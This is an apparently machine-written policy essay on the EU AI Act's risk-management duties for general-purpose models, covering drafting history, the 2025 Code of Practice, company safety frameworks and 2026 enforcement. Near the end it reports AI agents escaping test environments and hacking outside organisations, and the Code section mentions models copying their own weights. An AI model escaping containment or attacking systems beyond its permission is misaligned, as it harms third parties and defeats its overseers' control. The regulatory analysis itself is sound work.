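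A provider that claims infeasibility should record what it tried, which outside experts it asked and why the alternatives failed. The excuse could expire after a year, so the provider would have to check again. An honest provider would have to do some paperwork. Regulators should not punish a company for reporting that a safeguard failed, or companies will stop looking for failures.

### Three duties under these wordings

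The table applies the five phrases to the recruitment agency's tool, a test of Marlow's model and the copies that people have already downloaded.

| Phrase | Prevent all biased CV scoring | Test for aid to cyberattacks | Recall downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable | Covers well-known problems, such as bias by sex or age | Covers attacks that criminals already carry out | Covers the removal of safeguards, so Marlow must plan for it |
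| As far as technically feasible | Excuses bias that no method can remove by design | Excuses very little, since tests exist | Excuses almost everything once the copies have spread |
| State of the art | Requires current methods for measuring and reducing bias | Requires harder tests as models improve | Adds nothing, since no recall method exists |
| Proportionate | Allows fewer checks on rare combinations of traits | Allows a cheap test first | Requires cheap steps, such as closing the download page |
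| Acceptable residual risk | Allows a small gap that the firm can justify | Applies to the release decision, not to the test | Must be met before publication |

A duty to prevent all biased scoring may be impossible to meet even in theory, because people use "biased" in incompatible ways. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for a job that requires a forklift licence, which 60 of the older applicants and 40 of the younger ones have. A perfectly accurate tool shortlists only the 100 licence holders, so it selects 60% of the older group and 40% of the younger. To select half of each group, it would have to reject ten older applicants with a licence and accept ten younger applicants without one. If the law counted both unequal selection rates and wrong decisions as bias, no tool could comply.

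A feasibility clause would be a clumsy fix for this problem because better methods would not solve it. Lawmakers or regulators should specify which kind of unfairness matters for a given decision. The agency can then test for it, reduce it and justify the gap that remains.

The duty to test for aid to cyberattacks is much easier to perform. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that the Code requires companies to consider four risks by default, including cyber offence. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest, but it shows code containing a planted flaw to the model. BountyBench imitates the work of security experts more closely, but testers have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and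 appears to be the most expensive.

They suggest that a regulator could require the cheap test first. If a model fails even when told where to look, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, and the provider may be able to stop there. If it succeeds, the provider has learned little about real attacks and should move on to a harder test. This approach would suit Marlow's modest model. A company with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra should skip the cheap test, since everyone already knows the model will pass it.

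Even this duty becomes impossible to meet if it requires the provider to establish everything a model could do for an attacker. It should instead require tests of a stated quality, and perhaps further tests until the provider is reasonably confident about the risk.

Recalling downloaded weights is the clearest case of impossibility. Marlow has no control over the criminal's laptop, just as the garage had no control over other people's websites. Under the test from the Italian tax case, the difficulty is real and no alternative would bring every copy back. The criminal would keep his copy, but Marlow could still close its download page, ask other sites to remove their copies, warn the hospital and publish a safer version. A duty to take such reasonable steps would be feasible.

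A court might have some sympathy with a company that cannot withdraw weights it has published, but the company could have chosen not to publish them. The drafter should therefore make the main duty apply before publication, when Marlow can still keep the weights private.

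## How the legislature rewrote the duty, 2022 to 2026

Besides wording a demanding duty carefully, lawmakers can make it feasible by changing which companies owe it, which risks it covers and who fills in the details. The EU's lawmakers changed all three between 2022 and 2024. The table compares the Council's position of December 2022, the Parliament's of June 2023 and the Act they adopted in 2024.

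| | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Providers of general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes, except smaller firms and those that rule out such uses in good faith | Providers of all foundation models, including open-source ones | Providers of all GPAI models must document them; only providers of models with systemic risk must manage risks |
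| Which risks count? | Known and foreseeable risks "most likely to occur" to health, safety and fundamental rights | Reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Systemic risks at EU level |
| What must the provider do? | Meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, including Article 9 | Reduce the risks and document those it cannot mitigate | Document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, also evaluate it, mitigate risks, report incidents and keep it secure |
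| By what standard? | Acceptable residual risk and the state of the art, adapted for technical feasibility | "Appropriate" methods and the state of the art | The state of the art for evaluation and an "adequate" level of security, with no stated limit for mitigation |
| Who fills in the detail? | The Commission, in an implementing act | Mostly the law itself, with help from technical standards | A code of practice, and later technical standards |
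| What would Marlow owe? | The adapted Article 9 cycle | Risk reduction and a list of what remains | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data |

Marlow trained its model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so its prospective duty shrank from a full risk-management cycle to documentation. Under the Council's text, the largest providers could have avoided the duty by ruling out high-risk uses in good faith, but the final Act gives them no such exemption from its systemic-risk rules.

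The Council began to adapt the duty in its September 2022 draft, before the American paper arrived. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously sent the resulting text to ministers unchanged (Council of the EU, 2022).

### The Parliament's Article 28b

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One of them, Article 28b, instead applied to foundation models whatever their customers used them for, so Marlow would no longer have had to work through every entry on the high-risk list.

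The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, required providers to show that they had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" before and throughout development, for example by involving independent experts. After development, they had to document the "remaining non-mitigable risks".

Suppose Marlow's tests found that the model ranked older job applicants lower, that it misread some medical abbreviations, and that anyone who downloaded it could strip out its safeguards. Marlow might train away most of the first problem and some of the second. It would have no remedy for the third, so it would write that down.

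Article 28b addressed the objection that existing methods cannot remove some risks. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but Article 28b would have let a provider comply by reducing the risks it could and documenting the rest. The hospital would have benefited, because the provider would also have had to give companies further down the supply chain clear instructions and extensive documentation.

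An honest description of the scam risk would have helped the pensioners much less. Article 28b did not require a provider to keep a model off the market if the documented risk was too high. It also did not define "non-mitigable". Marlow cannot repair the criminal's copy, but it could have prevented the problem by not offering the model for download. If withholding a model counts as mitigation, very few risks are non-mitigable. If it doesn't, a provider could release almost any model as long as it documented the risks frankly.

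Other requirements in the article were harder to meet. A provider had to design its model to achieve "appropriate levels" of interpretability (how well people can understand why a model gives an answer) and corrigibility (how readily they can correct it), among other qualities. Researchers could not say what level of either was appropriate for a large language model, so the Parliament had replaced one technical difficulty with another. Article 28b also made no exception for small providers.

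The Parliament made some allowance for methods that did not yet exist. Providers would not have had to use energy-saving standards until those standards existed, and they could "experiment" with how they set up quality management.

Its Article 28a was also meant to help small customers. An unfair contract term that a company imposed on a small firm would not have been binding if the contract concerned components for a high-risk system. A supplier like Marlow would have had to prove that it had not imposed the term. The American remedy depends on customers getting enough information and help to manage risks themselves, and this article would have given the recruitment agency more bargaining power to ask for both. The final Act has no equivalent.

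### Codes instead of binding rules

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI and leave the models to mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young company that trained large models (Mistral and Aleph Alpha, respectively), which probably influenced their position.

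The three governments' concern about untested rules was reasonable, because a legislature that wrote a particular test into law in 2023 might have required providers to keep running it long after it stopped being useful. But without penalties, a company could have ignored the code whenever a rival seemed to be getting ahead, and most of the burden would have fallen on the most careful companies.

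Spain, which then chaired the work of the Council of the EU, proposed a compromise on 28 November. In a note to the other governments, the Council described the proposal as containing "only very limited obligations" and introducing codes of practice. The law would set out the duties, and providers could show that they met them by following an approved code. The Council said it had considered the latest feedback from the member states' governments. It did not mention the three countries or the United States in its explanation.

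There is therefore good evidence that EU governments shaped the compromise, but no comparable evidence that the American paper did. The US government may have influenced some of those governments, and the final Act does separate the original developer's responsibilities from its customers', as the paper had proposed. But software companies, scholars and several member states had also asked for responsibilities to be divided differently. After the ambassadors had agreed on the Council's text, ChatGPT's release changed the debate too.

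Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The final Act differs from the Spanish proposal in several ways that matter here.

| Question | Proposal of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| How much training computation creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities? | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What if a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU? | The law presumes a significant impact on the market, which can trigger the stricter duties | The Commission may take it into account when it designates a model |
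| Who must evaluate a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods? | Every GPAI provider | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| What about a general-purpose system that deployers can put directly to a high-risk use? | It must meet adapted high-risk requirements | No separate regime |
| What is the effect of following a code? | Presumed compliance, if the Commission has approved the code | A way to demonstrate compliance |

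The lower threshold made the Act stricter for the biggest models. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been well below the Spanish limit, though it would probably have been covered anyway because of its customer numbers. Marlow would also have had to notify the Commission if all of its 10,000 paying customers were registered businesses in the EU. It would then have had to accept the stricter duties or argue that its model posed no systemic risk.

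The proposal also kept the Council's 2022 solution for chatbots and similar systems. Under a footnote, a provider wishing to exclude high-risk uses would be expected to tell deployers so and add "proper technical means", such as blocking answers to certain prompts. This test would have been clearer than the good-faith exemption in Article 4c, though blocking every question about hiring would also block harmless ones.

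A further draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted open-weight models from most of the Act, but not from the duties for systemic risk. The provider of a very capable model therefore could not avoid those duties by releasing the weights.

### Which models face the stricter duties

Articles 51 to 55 contain the Act's main rules for GPAI models. The Commission uses training compute of 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if the model can also generate language, images or video. An earlier working paper suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Marlow's model is far above both figures.

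Under Article 51, as published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it used less computation. As technology changes, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

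The threshold mainly addresses the complaint about cost, because it spares most small providers the expensive duties. It is also easy to apply in advance. Suppose Marlow plans to train a model using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a day for 100 days. The run will total 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and pass the threshold on day 84. *Article 52* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires Marlow to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Marlow can calculate the total before training starts, so it cannot wait until day 84 to notify it.

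Marlow could contest the classification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It would have to substantiate this argument, and the Commission could reject it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the argument should concern the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company that had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP inefficiently could therefore show that its model was much weaker than the leading ones. Evidence of excellent safeguards or few customers would apparently not help.

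If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons. This protects the provider against a permanent mistake, but the provider would bear the extra costs in the meantime.

Article 53 covers documentation for authorities and customers, copyright, and the summary of training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. These duties apply to every GPAI provider, apart from the open-source exemptions, and they require little information that a company doesn't already have about its own model.

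Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. In the version reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must:

- evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
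- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Spanish proposal had not mentioned development. The addition makes sense because thieves can steal a model's weights before it goes on sale, and a model with access to tools can do damage during testing. However, the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act therefore leaves unclear how far the duty applies to a model that a company never releases.

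### What the split leaves out

The legislature chose to regulate models, which answered the complaint that a provider would have to assess every high-risk use. Marlow can describe its model without filling in the grid of 2,880 combinations. The recruitment agency, which knows its jobs and applicants, will have to carry out the Article 9 risk-management cycle for its hiring tool. This division of duties follows the American argument that customers have knowledge and control that the original provider lacks.

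It works less well where there is no responsible customer. Marlow's model is below the threshold, so unless the Commission designates it, Articles 53 to 55 do not require Marlow to reduce the risk of scam messages or improve any safeguard. The agency has no part in the messages, and the criminal will not comply with any duty. In the final Act, the legislature may have conceded more to mid-sized providers than the 2022 objection could justify, since Marlow was able to test the model and train it to refuse obvious scam requests before release.

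Other risks appear only when someone turns a model into a product. In a critique of the Act's uncertainty, Carey calls the Act's treatment of these risks a "blind spot", because providers of powerful models have many duties, while providers of systems built on those models may have only transparency duties unless the systems are high-risk. For example, a start-up might connect a leading model to thousands of small firms' computers to install and update their software. Its product may not be on the high-risk list, yet one bad update could stop all those firms from working.

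Article 55 narrows this blind spot. It covers systemic risks from the use of a model, so the model's provider has to consider what such products could do. But the provider cannot test this start-up's particular tools and permissions, and the AI Act may not require the start-up to do so, although it can.

The division also depends on the two companies talking to each other. Since 31 July 2026, a company that builds on a GPAI model has been able to complain to the European Commission if it believes the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The agency could use this channel if Marlow's documentation were missing or useless, but it may hesitate to report a supplier it cannot easily replace.

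### Whether "systemic risk" means anything definite

Providers above the threshold still have to work out which risks to manage. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

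Carey argues that "systemic risk" is mostly a stand-in for not knowing what the models will do. In finance, the term usually means that one institution's failure spreads to others, and regulators could study how this happened in 2008. With AI, it also covers harm from a model's interaction with society, such as damage to democracy, for which there is much less evidence. The Spanish proposal came close to making Carey's point when it described these models as ones whose outputs "may not be known and understood" at release.

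A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the definition depends on the model's rank rather than the danger it poses. If every leading model were harmless, the best of them would still qualify, and an older model that could help someone attack a power grid might stop qualifying because newer ones were better at it. The presumption based on training computation would still cover many older models, but their providers would have a stronger case for contesting it.

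Carey also objects to the threshold. It can miss a model that uses little computation in training but a lot when it answers questions, or a small model that someone builds into critical infrastructure. It can also capture a larger model that poses no systemic risk. The Commission's power to designate smaller models and the provider's right to contest classification partly address these problems, although the Commission must notice the danger before it can designate a model.

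Marlow can calculate in advance whether it will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, so Carey goes too far in saying that the threshold gives companies no certainty. But Marlow still cannot determine what it must look for once it crosses the threshold, or how much of the risk it must remove.

Carey uses an example from fisheries to show how law can fix a scientific assumption in place. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and keep the stock alive. Experts later questioned the rule because taking the largest fish harmed the genetic stock. An AI rule could go wrong in the same way if it required providers to prevent the harms that seemed most likely in 2023 and drew attention away from other harms.

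Leaving the details to a code of practice makes such mistakes easier to correct. It also answers the objection that existing methods are unreliable, because its drafters can change the methods without changing the law. But Bitkom had complained in 2022 about leaving the central requirements to the Commission, and a code moves them even further from the elected legislature. More than a thousand participants helped draft it, including companies that would have to follow it. Carey worries that they would favour risks that engineers can measure and neglect the rest.

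Carey had some grounds for this, because drafts of the Code put risks to fundamental rights in a secondary list for providers to consider. But when enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission named threats to fundamental rights, along with cyber offence and loss of control, as risks that providers must address. A company reading both might reasonably wonder how much work on fundamental rights is enough. Carey still thinks general-purpose AI needs regulation, so this argument supports a clearer list of risks rather than dropping the duty.

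### The 2026 AI Omnibus

By 2026 the rules for high-risk systems were proving hard to put into practice. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply, and member states were late in setting up authorities and arrangements for checking products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus, says these delays had made the burden "heavier than expected". It postponed Article 9 and the related requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and by a year, to August 2028, for those in regulated products.

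The lawmakers kept the duty but gave companies more time, assuming the standards would arrive. In doing so, they officially admitted that a duty can be too burdensome when nobody has explained how to perform it, but this doesn't show that risk management is impossible.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the GPAI duties on schedule. GPAI providers already had a code, so they were not waiting for standards in the same way. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed the standards for GPAI models to test the code first.

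The legislature postponed only one half of the divided duty, which leaves a gap. Marlow must already give the agency documentation to help it manage risks, but the agency does not have to run the Article 9 cycle until December 2027, 16 months after the AI Office began enforcing Marlow's side. If Marlow is spared because its customers will do the work, that justification is weaker until the law requires them to do it.

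The gap may last longer for some products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it could also discourage them from fixing defects. For example, a company could start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and continue for years without meeting Article 9, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. If it discovered that the tool ranked older applicants too low, a thorough repair might count as a significant change and trigger every requirement at once.

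The Omnibus strengthened some cooperation duties. Breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can now lead to fines, so a supplier risks one if it refuses to help the maker of a high-risk system. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. So one authority can examine both ChatGPT and the model inside it, which should reduce Carey's blind spot for the largest providers. National authorities remain responsible for most products that other companies build.

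The Omnibus also states that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create the presumption of conformity that the Spanish proposal would have granted. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, but it must still publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Providers can rely on a code assessed as adequate, but following it does not guarantee compliance.

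Elsewhere, the Omnibus replaced a duty of result with a duty of effort. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not "guarantee any specific level" of it.

The lawmakers used a more demanding formula for a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the Omnibus, the ban starts on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it if the system is meant to generate such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it reliably. The ban therefore covers misuse of general-purpose image generators whose providers never wanted anyone to make such material.

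The ban takes account of what a provider can control. It applies only if someone can produce the images without "significant technical modification" of the system, and the provider's response to reported misuse has to be reasonable for the way it released the product, including as open source. If a downloadable generator's only safeguard is a separate filter that users can disable by deleting a line of code, the provider will have trouble arguing that the deletion is a significant modification.

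## The Code of Practice and how providers have complied

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify how. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one method. Nine independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, led the drafting of the chapter. Anderljung had thought in 2022 that some models might already meet many of the draft Act's requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

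This chapter doesn't apply to Marlow's current model, which is too small. But suppose Marlow trains the larger model it was planning, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and signs the Code.

### What a signatory has to do

Marlow starts by writing a framework that explains how it will manage risk. It has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. In the framework, Marlow defines "tiers", levels of capability that call for extra safeguards, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. Marlow must review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it.

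Next, Marlow identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Marlow must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and write scenarios showing how each could cause harm. This is much less work than working through the grid of 2,880 combinations. The duty probably doesn't cover the criminal's messages to pensioners, unless the model would let him deceive people on a far larger scale than ordinary fraud does.

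To analyse each risk, Marlow gathers outside information, tests the model, traces the steps from the model to the harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm is. Its testers must be at least as good as the attackers in the scenario at drawing out a dangerous ability, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most such tests.

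Marlow then decides whether each risk is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is. It has to leave a safety margin because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail. For example, Marlow might decide that a model needs strict access controls if it completes a simulated attack on a small company network in half its attempts. With a margin, it might apply those controls from 20%, since users with better tools could raise the success rate after launch. (Both figures are invented.)

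If the risk is not acceptable, Marlow has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead with developing, selling or using the model. The Parliament's Article 28b had no such rule.

Marlow's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to remove them, given how Marlow releases the model. Marlow must also protect the weights from thieves, including a criminal team of about ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to €1 million to spend.

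Marlow should give the AI Office a report on the model by launch day. The report should justify Marlow's decision to go ahead and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's output from each test, so that officials can check how Marlow interpreted the results. Marlow updates the report when something important changes, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

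Finally, Marlow has to report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Days to report after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
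| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

Marlow then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It only has to report what it knows, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These deadlines are short but feasible because they start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a provider that never hears about an attack with a downloaded copy does not miss a deadline.

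### Where the duties give way

The Code addresses several of the objections from 2022. Nobody can put a reliable probability on a disaster that has never happened, so a provider may express its estimate in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Because a provider cannot monitor downloaded copies of its model, it may choose methods that do not require access to them, such as searching public forums and known malware. It must make "best efforts" to collect the information it needs for its forecasts.

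A provider's size also affects its duties. The EU counts a firm with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in yearly sales as a small mid-cap company. Marlow has 400 employees and about €36 million in sales, so it should qualify. It may then write a less detailed report and ask the AI Office to help arrange outside tests. Marlow still has to assess and reduce the risks, so this relief is much smaller than the exemption in the 2022 drafts, which Marlow was too big to use.

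The rule on outside evaluation deals sensibly with cases where a provider can't comply. In general, both the provider's own staff and independent experts must test the model. If Marlow searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified experts, it may go ahead without them. But it must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, rather than assume that the experts would have found no problems.

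Marlow can also save work by comparing a new model with an older one. Suppose it makes a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. It can treat the new version as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if three conditions hold:

- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new version scores no higher on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences;
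- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Marlow then doesn't need an outside evaluation for that risk. If the older model later turns out to be less safe than Marlow thought, Marlow has six months to find another model for comparison or do the full assessment.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but its test for older models is weak. Any model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the comparison without having gone through the full process, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company may have few such grounds because it never examined the model closely.

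Another exemption frees a provider from the Code's security measures if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download. There is little point in protecting a model's weights from theft when better ones are freely available. The exemption will cover more models as open-weight models improve, whether or not those open-weight models are safe.

The Code is much less flexible about the decision to release a model. A provider may not go ahead with a risk it considers unacceptable just because it cannot reduce that risk. This matters most for models with open weights. No safeguards can yet survive determined retraining, so a company that wants to publish the weights of a very capable model has to argue that the risk would be acceptable even with the safeguards removed. If it can't, it can offer the model only through an API, which restricts its business but still allows it to comply.

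### From the first draft to the final text

The experts published three drafts, the first in November 2024, before the final text of 10 July 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce, the US government and several large providers objected during the drafting. In February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the proposed requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible. The US government had written something similar in 2022.

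The first draft had six compulsory risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, but the final text has fewer. A model's ability to automate AI research is now one of many possible sources of risk, and models that create or improve other models are covered by the loss-of-control risk. Discrimination is now one of the examples a provider has to draw on when it looks for further risks.

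The Code's treatment of fundamental rights changed twice during drafting. By the third draft, in March 2025, providers only had to consider whether to assess risks to these rights. Members of the Parliament and others who had negotiated the Act protested that they had never intended the assessment to be voluntary. The final text makes fundamental rights one of the five areas every signatory must examine. But the duty to examine these risks may often have no further effect, because a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A provider could drop discrimination against job applicants from its list, for example, by arguing that much weaker models also discriminate.

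The structure also became simpler, with ten safety commitments instead of the sixteen in the third draft. But the final Code kept the main tasks from the first draft: a framework, a report to the AI Office, independent testing and incident reporting.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to American pressure. The chairs wrote that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced "challenging legal constraints". Companies wanted a shorter text, but other readers of the sixteen commitments may have wanted one too. The history does show that drafters could remove much of the burden without giving up the risk-management cycle.

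### Who signed and who refused

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and rejected the rest as harmful to innovation. So at least one company found the risk-management duties easier to accept than those on copyright and documentation.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Kaplan said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. These objections are mainly legal. A company can reasonably decline to commit to a measure that goes beyond the Act, even one it could easily carry out. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model that poses systemic risk.

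Signing is weak evidence that a company can do everything in the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. A company might sign for those benefits, and it might also expect words such as "appropriate" to give it enough leeway in how it complies. Still, these companies have lawyers and engineers who read the text closely, and few would have promised a regulator something they knew to be impossible when they could have refused, as Meta did.

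### What the companies' own frameworks contain

A better test is what companies had already committed to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve.

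The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four groups of equal weight. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for not mentioning the practice to 100% for describing an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

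Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

On their own, these low scores are weak evidence about feasibility, because the benchmark came from industries with decades of experience. To find out what was achievable, the researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on audits and 20% on risk models, while another scores 10% and 60%. Their averages are 50% and 35%, but a company that matched the first on audits and the second on risk models would average 70%.

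| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibilities | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for governance. The median score for having a risk officer independent of the product team was 0%, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. The Code asks for both kinds of oversight. Technical difficulty cannot explain the low scores, because neither requires a scientific breakthrough and a large company could set up both within months.

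A company that combined the best practices of all twelve providers would score lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, still far below the benchmark. The claim of technical difficulty therefore has more support here than in other areas. Stelling and colleagues found that plans for preventing loss of control mostly described open research. But some of the weak scores reflect a lack of effort. All twelve providers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, although a company can state the maximum harm it is willing to risk even if it cannot yet measure how close it is to that limit.

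Cohere's framework excludes risks from models that act autonomously or copy themselves because studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity". A signatory with a model that poses systemic risk could not exclude these risks for that reason, because loss of control is one of the four risks it must always assess. It could still describe the evidence as thin and its estimate as uncertain.

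An earlier study with the same lead author found that several companies' documents already mentioned most of the draft Code's safety measures. This is compatible with the later result, because many companies mention a practice somewhere in their documents but far fewer commit to it in detail.

### Having a policy, following it and making it work

The scores measure only what the frameworks promise, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. A draft of that framework had also set specific capability limits. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyber capabilities, and the final version, published a month after the model's release, omitted them.

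Whether a company signed the Code is also a poor guide to the quality of its policy. Cohere signed but had the lowest score. Meta refused to sign but came fourth overall and scored highest for modelling how a risk could lead to harm. Mistral signed but was one of six companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul. It may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen, because the Code requires publication only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

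The Code gives the AI Office more to check than these public documents do. Signatories must explain each launch decision and supply samples of test output, but most of this information still comes from the company. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 called for the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their training compute and test results (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

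Even a company that follows a good policy may fail to prevent harm. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores in the study, broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. These incidents do not make the companies' frameworks useless. Both companies build some of the most capable agents, and both disclosed what had happened, while a less careful company might not have noticed. But a high score for a written framework cannot replace evidence that the company's safeguards work.

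### Enforcement since August 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

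Two days later, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and seek fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million, far more than any of the estimated compliance costs for a single model. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU points to these penalties when critics ask whether the Act is strong enough.

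The Commission used its powers for the first time within weeks of the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

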